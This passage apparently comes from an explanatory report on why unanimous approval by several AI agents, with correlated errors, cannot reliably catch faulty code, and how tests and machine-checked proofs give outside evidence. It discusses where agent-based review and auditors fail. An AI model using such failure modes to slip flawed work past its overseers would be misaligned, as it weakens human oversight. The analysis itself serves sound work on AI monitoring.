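Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can do little if all the agents follow the same wrong reasoning, because the tree then has no fork to examine. An auditor with similar training may also accept the agents' false assumption, even when one agent has questioned it.

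### What votes cannot reveal

Suppose every agent approves two versions of the accounting program, one safe and one faulty. A rule based only on the votes must make the same decision about both, so it gets one of them wrong. Rejecting every unanimously approved version would block the safe one as well as the faulty one. Weighting the votes doesn't help, because the same agents gave the same answers about both versions.

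Adding agents doesn't remove this limit. In the hidden-score model, even the best rule based only on votes will sometimes be wrong if the agents' errors are correlated, however many agents vote. Li and Hai also prove that in a group of limited size, the best such rule's advantage over the best use of a single vote disappears as the correlations approach 1.

Labelled cases are one kind of outside evidence. They can show that 10% of the versions all agents approved were faulty, or that most of those faults involved old file formats. The company can then send versions with old file formats to a person. But past cases can't show which of two similar versions is faulty.

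A test can catch faults that all the agents overlook, because its result depends on what the program does. Suppose 90% of the versions that all the agents approve are safe, and a test detects 80% of the faults they overlook and never fails a safe version. If a version passes, the probability that it is safe rises to 97.8% (0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2)). If it fails, it is certainly faulty. Asking more copies of the same agents would leave the probability at about 90%.

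In Li and Hai's code-review task, running the official tests would have exposed all 157 programs with a planted fault, because the researchers had kept only faults that the tests could detect. Tests in ordinary use are less complete. Tests that the agents write may also miss the agents' own mistakes. If the agents have misunderstood how the program should save files, they may write a test that checks for the wrong result.

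A proof can cover cases that no one thought to test. If a computer checks every step, it will reject a faulty one even if all the agents find it convincing. But the proof only shows that the program meets its specification. If the agents specified the wrong file format, a program that provably follows the specification will still corrupt files.
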